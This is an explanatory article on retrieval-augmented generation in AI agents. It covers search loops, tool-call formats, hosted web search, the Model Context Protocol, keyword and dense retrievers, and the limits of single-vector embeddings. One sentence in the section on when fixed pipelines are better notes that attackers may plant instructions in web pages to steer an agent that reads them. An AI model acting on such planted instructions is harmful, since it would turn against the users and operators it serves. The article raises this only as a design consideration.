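# Retrieval-augmented generation in AI agents: search as a tool, grounding, and injected instructions

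## What changes when an agent does the searching

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, for text relevant to a question and gives that text to a language model, which uses it to write an answer. In the original form of the technique, an engineer fixes the sequence in advance as one search followed by one answer. In an AI agent, the model runs the search itself, writing the queries, choosing which results to open, and deciding when to stop searching.

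Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested a Microsoft system on company filings of about 140 pages, or about 116,000 tokens, each. They gave the system a working budget of 128,000 tokens, which a single filing would nearly fill.

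Apart from the text it is given, a model can draw only on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These stop changing when training ends, so a model that finished training in spring has learned nothing of the summer's news. It also never saw a private company's contracts. Further training could add such material, but Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, point out that this requires access to the parameters, which is unavailable for many commercial models, and can damage abilities the model already had. Supplying outside documents avoids both problems. It also lets the model cite a passage for the reader to check, which the model cannot do when it answers from its parameters, though the cited passage may not support the answer.

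### The design of 2020

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from a 2020 paper by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. That is about two billion words, far too many for any context window, so the system had to select a few passages for each question. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the vectors went into an index. A second network turned the question into a vector, and the index returned the passages whose vectors matched it best (the top five or ten during training). A language model with 400 million parameters then took the question and these passages as input and generated an answer.

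In one version of the system the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ was

$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z|x)\, p(y|x,z)$$

where $z$ runs over the retrieved passages. An answer does well if passages that match the question also make the answer likely. Most later systems drop the sum, paste all the passages into the model's input at once, and leave the weighing to the model.

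On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the system gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best model that relied on its parameters alone, which had 11 billion of them. Lewis and colleagues also tested whether they could update the system's knowledge by swapping the index without retraining the model. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With an index built from the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When asked for the 2018 leaders with the outdated 2016 index, it got only 4% right.

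### A question that one search cannot answer

A single search can fall short on a question like "Who was president of the United States when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened?", which requires finding the year the bridge opened and then who was president that year. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a question of the same form to explain this limitation.

A one-pass system asked who was US president when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened sends the whole question to the index. With luck, one of the passages it gets back gives the opening date, 19 March 1932. The system also needs a passage about Herbert Hoover, president from 1929 to 1933, but that passage probably mentions neither Sydney nor a bridge, so it matches the question no better than a passage about any other president. Fetching twenty passages instead of five may not help, since the one about Hoover could rank anywhere.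 A query with "1932" in it would find him easily, but the system can't write that query until it has found the opening date. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the general difficulty as a dependency that a single round of retrieval cannot resolve, because what a later step needs depends on a conclusion from an earlier one.

(A present-day model would know about Hoover without searching. It would not know who headed the purchasing department when a particular firm signed a particular contract, and that question has the same shape.)

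An agent handles the question differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model and the ordinary software around it, called the harness. The harness passes the question to the model along with a description of a search tool. The model first outputs a request to search for "Sydney Harbour Bridge opening date". The harness runs the search and adds the resulting passages to the model's context. The model uses the date to request a second search, "US president March 1932", and gets back a passage with the dates of Hoover's term. It then answers, citing both passages. If the first search had returned only an account of the bridge's steelwork, the model could have reworded the query and tried again, which a one-pass system cannot do.

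Mishra and colleagues write this loop down as a decision process. At step $t$ the model has a memory $M_t$, which holds the question and everything gathered so far. It picks an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t|M_t)$. The action may be a search with a query of the model's own, a step of reasoning, a call to some other tool, or a decision to stop. If the action is a search, the result $o_t$ joins the memory:

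$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{o_t\}$$

The cycle repeats until the model stops or reaches a maximum number of steps. In the bridge example, the first memory contains only the question. The next also contains "19 March 1932", and the second query depends on that date. One-pass RAG doesn't need a policy because it always searches once and then answers, regardless of what the memory contains.

### Who decides the next step

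The main distinction in this subject is whether the designer fixes the order of steps in advance, as in a pipeline, or the model chooses the steps at run time, as in an agent. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* draws this distinction for AI systems in general and calls the fixed kind "workflows". Tang and colleagues draw it for retrieval, and add that a designer's fixed plan may contain loops.

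Repeated retrieval does not by itself make a system agentic. An engineer could write a pipeline that answers the bridge question by having a model split it in two, searching for the first half, inserting the result into the second half, and searching again. The pipeline would find Hoover, but it would also run two searches on a question that needed none and stop after two on a question that needed four. Some real methods work similarly. IRCoT, for example, alternates between retrieving passages and writing a step of reasoning, and uses each step as the next query. The model writes the queries, but the program fixes the order of the steps, so Tang and colleagues class the method as iterative rather than agentic.

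FLARE and Self-RAG are borderline cases. FLARE triggers a search whenever the model has low confidence in its next sentence, so the designer sets the rule but the timing depends on the model. In Self-RAG, the model signals when it needs a passage and grades what comes back, but it controls little else. It seems best to treat agency in retrieval as a matter of degree, based on how many decisions (whether to search, what to ask, where to look, when to stop) the designer has handed over to the model.

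Product labels don't reliably show whether a system uses earlier results to choose its next search. Microsoft's search documentation describes its "agentic retrieval" feature as a multi-query pipeline, in which a language model breaks a complex question into sub-queries and the service runs them in parallel. Queries that run in parallel cannot use each other's results, so the sub-query about the president could contain the year 1932 only if the model already knew the date. An agent can still call this service as a tool, in which case the agent makes the decisions that depend on earlier results.

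### From WebGPT to deep research

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, was an early example of a language model controlling its own web searches. It connected GPT-3 to a text-only browser that used Microsoft's Bing. At each step the model received a written summary of the browser's current state and issued a command: run a search, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, quote a passage, or finish. It then composed an answer from the quoted passages. GPT-3 could not use the command format without training, so the researchers collected about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better, and used them to train a scoring model. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the scoring model ranked highest. Human judges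 preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

A year later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few written examples could replace the demonstrations. Google's PaLM model was given six worked examples in which a line of reasoning ("thought") led to an action, then an observation, then another thought. The model continued in the same way on new questions. It could search for a Wikipedia page by name, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. The cycle of thought, action and observation is still recognisable in agents today.

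Early scores were modest. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, slightly fewer than the 29.4% that the same model reached by reasoning from memory. This was partly because the researchers had deliberately made the search tool weak, so that it returned only the first five sentences of a page. Searching changed the kinds of mistakes more than the score. Yao and colleagues read 200 runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model worked from memory, and for none of the failures they examined when it searched. The searching model's failures came mostly from bad reasoning or repeating the same steps in a loop (47%) and from searches that returned nothing useful (23%). The highest score, 35.1%, came from combining the two methods. The model searched first, and if it had no answer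 after seven steps, it took a majority vote among 21 answers from memory.

Researchers then trained models to use tools. At Meta, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to decide which tools to call, when, and with what inputs, from only a handful of demonstrations per tool. The tools included a search engine, a calculator and a calendar. Later researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards runs that end well, to train models to search. By 2025 companies were selling "deep research" products, agents that search through many rounds before writing up what they found. *A Survey of Large Language Model-Based Search Agents* (Xi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's Deep Research as a leading example.

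In 2026 agents search private collections as well as the web. Suresh and colleagues built their system for companies' internal files, ran pre-production trials, and tested it on technical support questions and financial filings. Agents are also commonly used in customer support, where they may consult a customer's order history as well as the help pages.

### When a fixed pipeline is the better choice

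Letting an agent control the search can improve results considerably. On BRIGHT, a benchmark built from questions on online forums, Suresh and colleagues measured recall@1, the share of relevant documents that a system puts in first place. A single search scored 8.4%. An agent that used the same search engine, and could also open documents and look inside them, scored 49.6%. This sixfold gain somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because the company search engine sacrifices accuracy for speed and scale. The best one-pass retriever in the comparison scored 27.8%, which reduces the agent's advantage to a factor of 1.8. Some of the remaining gain may come from reading more text rather than choosing better searches, since the agent used 52,300 tokens per question and the single search used 20,400. On the financial filings, the agent answered 92% of questions correctly, compared with 24%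 for a traditional RAG system, but it used nearly eight times as many tokens as a single search.

Other results are less favorable to agents. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared an agent with a pipeline that decided whether a question needed retrieval, rewrote the query, and re-sorted the results with a separate model before answering. Neither was consistently better. The agent was better at rewriting queries, while the pipeline got better documents because of the re-sorting. The agent gained little from being able to search again. It did so about 10% of the time, and roughly half of the documents it then got were ones it already had. It used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline and took 1.5 times as long.

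The experiment used older models (GPT-4o and the Qwen3 family), and newer ones may make better use of a second search. The choice of questions probably matters more, because they came from datasets that average between one and three relevant documents per question, and few of them resemble the bridge question. Ferrazzi and colleagues therefore provide good evidence about simple questions but limited evidence about questions whose second query depends on the first answer.

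Practical advice for simple questions is fairly consistent. Tang and colleagues consider a single fixed pass the right default when queries are simple and the corpus is well indexed. Anthropic tells developers that one model call with retrieval and a few examples is usually enough. Microsoft recommends its multi-query service for new projects, but acknowledges that the classic design is faster, has fewer parts, and may be the best choice for some applications. Microsoft (2025) offers both approaches in a connector for agent developers, with a fast mode for single lookups and a slower one for questions with several steps.

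An agent is slower and costs more than a pipeline with fixed steps, even when its answers are better, because each extra step is another call to the model with more text to process than the last. The pipeline takes about the same time for every question, and an engineer can test each step separately, while an agent may take two steps or fifteen. Retrieved text can also influence what the agent does next, which gives an attacker a reason to plant instructions in a web page. A shop that answers questions about opening hours and returns from forty tidy help pages has no reason to accept these drawbacks, but the firm that wants to know who ran purchasing when it signed an old contract probably does.

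## How a search tool works inside an agent

Suppose the firm with the old contract uses an agent to search its files, and an employee asks who ran purchasing when the firm signed with a fictional supplier called Ashdown Paper. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or contact a search engine itself. The harness has to recognise when some of that text is a request, carry it out, and show the model the results.

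### One call from start to finish

Before the model receives the question, the harness puts a description of each tool into its context. A description usually has a name, a few sentences on what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. This is the model's only information about the tool. If the firm's index only goes back to 2012 and the description leaves that out, the model may take an empty result to mean that an older contract never existed. Developers also add general instructions. Suresh and colleagues instructed the model in their Microsoft system, AgenticRAG, to search before answering when it was uncertain, to reuse earlier results instead of repeating a search, and to cite a source whenever it used one.

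The model then either answers or writes a call in a fixed format. For the Ashdown question, the call might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_1",
  "name": "search",
  "arguments": {
    "queries": ["Ashdown Paper contract signature date",
                "Ashdown Paper supply agreement signed"]
  }
}
```

The harness checks the arguments against the schema and sends the two queries to the search engine. The model does nothing in the meantime. When the results arrive, the harness adds them to the context under the same identifier:

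```json
{
  "id": "call_1",
  "results": [
    { "ref": "doc_1",
      "title": "Ashdown Paper supply agreement (final)",
      "extract": "...signed by both parties on 3 June 2014..." },
    { "ref": "doc_2",
      "title": "Supplier review 2019",
      "extract": "...Ashdown Paper met its delivery targets..." }
  ]
}
```

The harness then runs the model again on the whole record: instructions, tool descriptions, question, call and result. It has to send everything because the model keeps nothing between runs. The record now contains a date, so the model can search for "head of purchasing June 2014". It could also open the first document to check that the June agreement is the original contract and not a renewal. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary answer instead of another call.

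Since a model might keep searching indefinitely, the harness also sets a limit. AgenticRAG allows 15 rounds, then makes the model answer from whatever it has found. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lets the developer cap the number of searches. Failed searches count towards the cap, and a call beyond it returns an error code instead of results. Unless the harness labels an answer forced by the limit, it can look just like one the model wrote because it had found the evidence.

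### AgenticRAG's four tools

Suresh and colleagues gave their agent four tools connected to the company's existing search engine. The first, `search`, accepts up to five queries in one call and returns up to ten results for each, with duplicates removed. Each result has a short extract, a title, a filename, a file type and a reference number, which the model can pass to the next two tools.

`find` searches one document for particular words and returns up to two passages for each pattern. An optional mode matches by meaning instead of wording. `open` returns a window of up to 1,800 lines, starting at any line. A header gives the window's position in the document, such as lines 0 to 1,799 of 3,000, which shows that there is more to read. A model would use `find` to get the revenue figure from a long filing, and `open` to read the notes around a table it has already located.

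These tools can load about 11,000 tokens at a time, so a dozen uses would fill the system's budget of 128,000 tokens. The harness warns the model at 90% of the budget and, at the limit, forces it to use the fourth tool, `summarize`. The model writes down its reasoning so far and lists the references to keep. The harness then deletes the retrieved text from all other references, and the loop continues.

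An agent produces an answer and not a ranked list of documents, which makes it awkward to compare with a retriever. Suresh and colleagues got round this by having the model score the relevance of each document it cited, and they took the order of the scores as the ranking. These are the averages on the BRIGHT questions:

| Version | Recall@1 | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One search, no agent | 8.4% | 1.0 |
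| Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.6% | 4.5 |
| Agent with GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini without `summarize` | 43.3% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5-mini with `find` matching words only | 46.3% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5-mini with one query per search | 44.8% | 6.8 |

The first row is a very weak baseline. Even BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s, scored 11.4% on the same questions. The best one-pass retriever scored 27.8%, so the agent's lead over it is much smaller than the table suggests.

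In the last three rows, Suresh and colleagues removed one component at a time to measure its contribution. No removal changed recall by more than three points, well within the reported margins of error of about eight points either way. The researchers suggest that dropping the meaning-based mode of `find` helped slightly because it left time for more searching, but chance could explain the difference just as well. The clear effect is that a model needs about two fewer calls per question when it can send several queries at once. The test of `summarize` is not very informative, because GPT-5-mini used that tool on only about 6% of questions.

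The agent did worst on questions about Pony, a little-known programming language, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a recall@1 of only 7.1%. Part of the reason is the measure itself, since a Pony question has about seven relevant documents on average, and a system that ranks one of them first has found only 14% of them. But recall@3 was also low, at 18.8%, when three correct documents would give 43%. Suresh and colleagues explain that they built the system to find one or two valuable documents, while these questions require many.

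The design worked much better on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. GPT-5-mini answered 94% of the 150 questions correctly when given the right pages and 92% when it had to find them itself, a difference of about three answers. Most of the remaining errors probably come from reading and calculation, which better searching would not fix. On WixQA, a set of customer-support questions, the agent scored 0.96 for factual accuracy and the best one-pass system scored 0.85. The gap is smaller here probably because only 27% of the questions draw on more than one help article.

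### Searching again or reading further

None of these tests removed `find` and `open` altogether, so they cannot separate the benefit of searching repeatedly from the benefit of reading inside documents. The French AI company Mistral measured the two separately in a test on FinanceBench with a larger collection of 368 filings, reported in *Agentic Search. More accurate and efficient results from your AI systems* (2026). With a single search, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 answered 26.7% of the questions correctly. Allowing unlimited searches raised this to 79.3%, and adding tools for moving around inside documents raised it to 86%. Mistral's own model gained 47 points from repeated searching and 9 from the reading tools.

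The reading tools also cut token use by 24% for one model and 34% for the other, because the models could look up a figure directly instead of repeating broad searches to find it. Mistral sells this product and ran the test itself, so the exact effect sizes deserve some caution. Still, repeated searching helped far more here than it did on the simpler questions in Ferrazzi and colleagues' study.

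Mistral gives an example from a collection of US Treasury bulletins. The task is to total the monthly defence spending for 1953. The first search returns bulletins that each cover part of the year, and a model limited to one search has to stop with figures for January to June. The agent instead adds "1954" to its query and finds the February 1954 bulletin, where one table lists all twelve months. It opens the page and adds up the monthly figures, getting 44,463 million dollars. The first results make it easier to notice that a full year's figures appear in the following year's publication, which leads to the better query.

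### Web search as a hosted service

Developers can let an agent search the public web without building these tools, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer hosted versions. The company runs the model and the search on its own servers and returns the answer with a record of the searches. OpenAI's *Web search* describes three actions much like Microsoft's: search, open a page, and find text within a page. Google has one tool that writes and runs search queries. Google's *URL context* describes a second tool, which reads up to 20 pages per request and fetches a live page only if there is no stored copy. Anthropic also offers page fetching as a separate tool.

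In all three, a model can start with search results and go on to whole pages, but the developer can't easily find out what text it read. Anthropic returns the content of each search result in encrypted form, along with the page's address, title and age. Google's sample response contains the queries and a ready-made display of suggested searches, but none of the source text used for the answer. Someone trying to work out why a model got a fact wrong may have only the query and the link, and the page may have changed since the search.

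A system with a search tool is not necessarily an agent. In the version of OpenAI's search tool that Microsoft offers through its Azure cloud service, a model running without reasoning follows a one-pass design: it sends the user's question directly to the search and answers from the top results.

Web pages take up a lot of room in the model's context. In a sample record from Google, a question of 27 tokens brings in 10,309 tokens of page text. OpenAI lets developers set the amount of search text the model receives to low, medium or high. It also limits the context for web search to 128,000 tokens, even for models with larger windows. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, the model writes a short program that filters the results before any of them enter the context. For a question about two share prices, the program might keep only the lines with prices and earnings. This saves tokens,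 but the program selects text before the model has read it, so it could drop a correction in the next paragraph.

Developers can also restrict where the results come from. OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains, and Anthropic accepts a list of either kind but not both. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* shows how to exclude domains. A hospital, for example, might allow only a few medical sites and accept that the agent will sometimes find nothing.

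The citations differ in how easy they are to check. OpenAI and Google attach a link to a stretch of the answer, marked by its start and end positions, and the reader has to find the supporting passage on the page. Anthropic also includes up to 150 characters of the source text, but this excerpt can be too short to support the whole claim. In Anthropic's own example, the answer gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's date and place of birth, while the quoted text confirms the date but ends before naming a place. OpenAI can also return a list of every URL the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

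### The Model Context Protocol

Hosted web search will not find the Ashdown contract because it is in the firm's private files. Someone has to connect the firm's own search engine to the agent, and in the past each AI application could need a different connector. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to search engines, databases, files and other tools. Linking ten applications to twenty data sources could take 200 separate connectors, but with a shared standard each application and each source needs only one implementation, for a total of thirty.

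Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). The project's announcement of its July revision reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Under the protocol, the firm runs a server, a program that offers the search tool to outside applications. The AI application, called the host, acts as the harness. It first requests a list of tools from the server and receives each tool's name, description and input schema, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out. The host passes these to the model. When the model writes a call, the host sends the tool's name and arguments to the server and puts the reply into the model's context. The cycle is the same as before, except that the search tool can now come from a different company than the harness.

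The specification distinguishes two kinds of error. If the host asks for a tool that does not exist, the server reports a fault in the request, which the model is unlikely to be able to fix. If the model supplies a date in the wrong format, the server explains the problem in an ordinary tool result, which the host should show to the model so that it can correct the date and try again.

Since the July revision, each request must also be self-contained, with no session linking it to earlier ones. To connect two calls, a server gives the model an identifier, which the model sends back with the next call. AgenticRAG's reference numbers work much the same way.

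The Model Context Protocol (MCP) design keeps the full conversation with the host, so a search server should receive the query but not the discussion that led to it. The query can still reveal a good deal. A search for "Ashdown Paper breach of contract penalty" would reveal to an outside server what the firm is worried about. The standard governs only the form of the exchange, so using a poor search engine through MCP doesn't improve its results.

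### Handing searches to other agents

Unless the harness removes them, results stay in the agent's context, and the model processes them again at every later step. Anthropic bills accordingly, counting search results as input in later rounds of searching and in later turns of the conversation. If each search adds $r$ tokens and the agent searches $n$ times before it answers, the total amount of result text that the model processes is

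$$r(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{r\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

Twelve searches that return 5,000 tokens each would come to 390,000 tokens, although the results themselves amount to only 60,000.

One way to reduce this is to split the work among several agents. A lead agent gives each part of the question to a sub-agent, which has its own context, runs its own searches and sends back a short summary. If three sub-agents run four searches each, they process 50,000 tokens apiece, or 150,000 in total. With summaries of 500 tokens, the lead agent reads just 1,500 tokens of findings and has plenty of room left for the rest of the task. The sub-agents can also work at the same time, which shortens the wait. (These figures leave out the instructions that each sub-agent needs. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which narrows the difference in price but does not free any room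 in the context.)

A sub-agent's summary saves tokens by leaving things out, but the sub-agent chooses what to omit without seeing the whole task. Suppose the lead agent needs to know who was head of purchasing when the firm signed the Ashdown contract on 3 June 2014. The sub-agent reads a staff notice saying that Jane Pryce took the job on 16 June, but reports only that she took it in June 2014. The lead agent would then name the wrong person, and nothing in the summary would suggest a mistake. If the sub-agent also returns the document's reference and the relevant lines, the lead agent can check, although each check uses some of the tokens that the summary saved. AgenticRAG's `summarize` tool offers a compromise within a single agent by keeping the text of the chosen sources alongside the notes.

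Some questions, including the Ashdown one, do not divide well, because sub-agents working at the same time, like parallel queries, cannot use each other's results. They may also repeat each other's searches. Delegation works better when the parts are independent. For example, a firm that wants the notice period in each of forty supplier contracts can give each sub-agent a few contracts to read. Delegation might also help with broad questions like those about Pony, which require many documents, but Suresh and colleagues tested only a single agent on them.

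## How the documents are searched

A search tool passes the model's query to a retriever, the component that scores passages against a query and returns the best few. If the firm's files make up 100,000 passages and the tool returns ten, the model receives none of the other 99,990, even if the contract it needs ranks eleventh. The agent can send another query, but the same retriever will score the passages against that one too.

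### Splitting documents into passages

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts each document into passages, or chunks, and puts them in an index. The simplest program cuts after a fixed number of tokens and lets neighbouring passages overlap slightly. Tang and colleagues point out that such a cut can split a thought, so that the index describes only a fragment of it. Adaptive methods cut at natural boundaries, for instance by using a language model to find where the subject changes. Late chunking runs the whole document through a neural network before cutting it, so the numbers representing each passage also reflect the surrounding text. Both methods take extra computing time for every document.

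Splitting a document in the wrong place can be especially harmful in tables. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, measured this effect in the annual accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, a 780-page report in which 87% of the non-empty lines are table rows. Some tables give amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million). The unit appears only in a header, typically 13 lines above the figure. When the report was split into fixed passages of 800 characters, 67% of the passages containing figures had no unit. A model reading one of these could misstate an amount by a factor of 100, and nothing in the passage would reveal the mistake.

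Fewer passages lacked a unit when they were longer and when a program copied the nearest headers into each one. With both changes, at 2,000 characters, only 0.3% of the passages lacked a unit. About 29% still lacked the financial year, and that share barely changed for passage lengths from 800 to 4,000 characters, because the accounts often state the year once for a table that runs over many pages.

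### Scoring by keywords

BM25, the keyword formula that served as a baseline in the AgenticRAG tests, scores a passage by the query words it contains. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive it from a probabilistic model of relevance. For a query $Q$ with words $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and a passage $D$, the score is

$$\text{score}(D,Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{IDF}(q_i) \cdot \frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D) + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

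Here $f(q_i,D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, $|D|$ is the passage's length in words, and avgdl is the average passage length in the corpus. The developer chooses $k_1$ and $b$. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020) uses BM25 to match lines on shop receipts with entries in an index, with the common values $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$.

The first factor, inverse document frequency (IDF), gives rare words more weight. If $N$ is the number of passages and $n(q_i)$ the number that contain the word, then

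$$\text{IDF}(q_i) = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n(q_i) + 0.5}{n(q_i) + 0.5}\right)$$

Suppose the firm has 10,000 passages, of which 20 contain "Ashdown" and 3,000 contain "contract". The weights are then 6.19 for "Ashdown" and 1.20 for "contract".

The fraction limits the effect of repetition. In a passage of average length, it equals 1 for a single occurrence, 1.38 for two and 1.96 for ten, and it never exceeds 2.2. A passage that mentions Ashdown once therefore scores 6.19, while a passage that repeats "contract" ten times without naming the supplier scores only 2.4. The setting $k_1$ controls how quickly further repetitions stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls how much the score is adjusted for passage length. Long passages contain more words of every kind, so a single occurrence in a passage of twice the average length counts for 0.71 instead of 1.

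BM25 needs no training and runs efficiently on ordinary computers. It works well for names, part numbers and code, where the exact string matters. It ignores word order and doesn't match synonyms. In a search for "head of purchasing", the word "procurement" doesn't raise the score of a notice about a new procurement director. An agent can search again with the synonym if it generates one.

### Scoring by meaning

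Dense retrieval compares vectors instead of words, as the 2020 RAG system of Lewis and colleagues did. Researchers call these vectors embeddings. To score a passage, the retriever takes the inner product of the query's vector, $E_Q(q)$, and the passage's vector, $E_P(p)$, by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

$$s(q,p) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p)$$

If each vector had only two numbers, a query at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 against one at (0.8, −0.6). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

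Separate neural networks produce the query and passage vectors, so the system can index the passage vectors in advance, as *RocketQA* (2020) explains. When a query arrives, the system only has to compute the query's vector and find the closest passage vectors.

The networks learn from questions paired with a passage $p^+$ that answers them and several passages $p_1^-, \dots, p_m^-$ that do not. Training commonly reduces a loss of the form

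$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s(q,p_j^-)}}$$

which falls as the right passage's score rises above the others. According to *RocketQA*, both the number and the quality of the wrong passages affect the result. A passage about football is easy to tell apart from the Ashdown contract, so it teaches the networks little. A contract with a different paper supplier is more useful because it forces them to learn finer distinctions.

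A trained retriever can match "purchasing" with "procurement" because the two words occur in similar contexts. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oguz and colleagues, 2020) showed that a fairly simple version could outperform keyword search on questions of the kind it had trained on. The advantage does not carry over to every task. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which plain BM25 keyword search helped a language model more than three popular dense retrievers did. Representing a passage as a single vector can also make it harder to distinguish two invoice numbers that differ by a digit.

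### Combining and re-sorting results

Since keyword and dense retrieval tend to miss different passages, many systems run both. Combining the results takes some care because the scores are on different scales. A BM25 score of 9 and an inner product of 0.8 say nothing about which passage is better. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Buettcher described in 2009, avoids the problem by using only each document's position in the lists:

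$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{k + \text{rank}_r(d)}$$

The sum runs over the retrievers $r$, and $k$ is a constant, often 60. A document that comes first in one list and tenth in the other scores $1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307$. A document that comes third in both scores $1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317$ and ranks higher. The large constant makes first place worth only slightly more than third. With $k = 0$, the scores would be 1.1 and 0.67, and the order would reverse.

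The same constant penalises a document that only one retriever finds. If each list has 100 results, a document ranked first on one and missing from the other scores 0.0164, slightly less than a document ranked 61st on both. This is a problem when the query is an invoice number that only BM25 can match. Developers can give one retriever more weight, but they usually have to tune the weights on sample questions.

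A reranker then re-sorts the combined list. It is usually a cross-encoder, which processes the query and a passage together, so it can detect that a passage concerns a renewal and not the original contract. This makes it more accurate than a dense retriever, which has to represent the passage before the query is available. But a cross-encoder must process every candidate again for each query, so systems apply it only to the first few dozen or hundred results, and it can't recover a passage that the first search missed. A general language model can also rerank passages by sorting a list of them or comparing them in pairs.

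ColBERT, a retriever that Tang and colleagues describe, stores one vector for every token in a passage. For each token in the query, it finds the best-matching token in the passage, then adds up the scores of these matches. This preserves more detail than a single vector per passage and takes far less computation than a cross-encoder, but the index is larger.

Combining retrievers and reranking their results does not always improve on using one retriever alone. In a test by Tamang and colleagues with 51 questions about the Gujarat accounts, BM25 alone led to correct answers 51.0% of the time and dense retrieval 15.7%. A hybrid of the two, reranked with a cross-encoder, reached 29.4%. The test doesn't show whether the fusion or the cross-encoder caused the drop from BM25's result, but both the dense retriever and the reranker would have difficulty distinguishing thousands of similar figures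 in similar tables.

### The limits of a single vector

Better training can improve a dense retriever, but some combinations of documents may remain impossible to retrieve together. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved that if each document gets a single vector of $d$ numbers, then for any fixed $d$, some collections contain sets of documents that no query can return with a clear gap in score between them and the rest.

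The proof starts with $n$ documents and requires that, for every possible set of $k$ of them, some query returns exactly that set. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sets, which is about 50 million for pairs ($k = 2$) drawn from 10,000 documents. All vectors have length 1. For each set's query, every document in the set must outscore every document outside it by at least $2\gamma$, a margin that allows for rounding and noise.

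For any two different sets $S$ and $T$, some document $i$ is in $S$ but not in $T$, and some document $j$ is in $T$ but not in $S$. The query for $S$ must score $i$ above $j$ by at least $2\gamma$, and the query for $T$ must score $j$ above $i$ by at least $2\gamma$. The vectors for $i$ and $j$ have length 1, so they are at most 2 apart, and the two queries must therefore be at least $2\gamma$ apart.

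A ball of radius $\gamma$ around each query therefore overlaps with none of the others, and all the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, which limits how many small balls fit:

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^d \quad\text{and so}\quad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

With a margin of $\gamma = 0.1$ and a million documents, each vector needs at least 12 numbers for the search to be able to return every pair, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The proof therefore rules out some large sets of results but barely restricts pairs. The bound also shrinks towards zero as the margin does.

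The actual requirement is higher than this minimum. Weller and colleagues let an optimiser adjust the vectors directly, without any text, to return every pair. For 100 documents, it needed more than 18 numbers per vector, where the formula gives 4. Extending the trend from these small experiments, they estimated that 1,024 numbers could handle all pairs from about 4 million documents, and 4,096 numbers all pairs from about 250 million. A real retriever has to compute its vectors from text, so it will probably handle fewer documents.

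A test called LIMIT has 50,000 documents, each listing things that an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries is a question about who likes one particular thing, and has two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a group of 46 people, because 46 people form 1,035 pairs, just enough for each query to have a different pair.

These questions are easy to answer from the lists, yet the embedding models struggled to get 20% of the correct documents into the first 100 results. Training one of them on similar examples raised its recall@10 from near zero to only 2.8%, so unfamiliar material was not the main cause. BM25 scored almost perfectly. In effect, it gives each word in the vocabulary its own dimension, so it can represent far more combinations of documents. ColBERT-style retrieval did much better than the single-vector models but was still far from solving the test.

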